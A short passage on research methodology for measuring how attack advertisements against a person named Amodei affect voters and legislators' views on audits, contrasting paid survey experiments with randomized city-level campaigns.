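People in such an experiment read the attack because someone pays them to, while most voters would scroll past it. To measure the effect of a real campaign, researchers could run advertisements attacking Amodei in randomly chosen cities and interview the same people in those cities and others before and after. News of a resignation or a hacking incident would reach every city, so a difference between cities with and without the advertisements would probably be due to the advertisements. There are too few legislators for such an experiment, but researchers could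 compare what legislators said about audits before and after the attacks on Amodei began.
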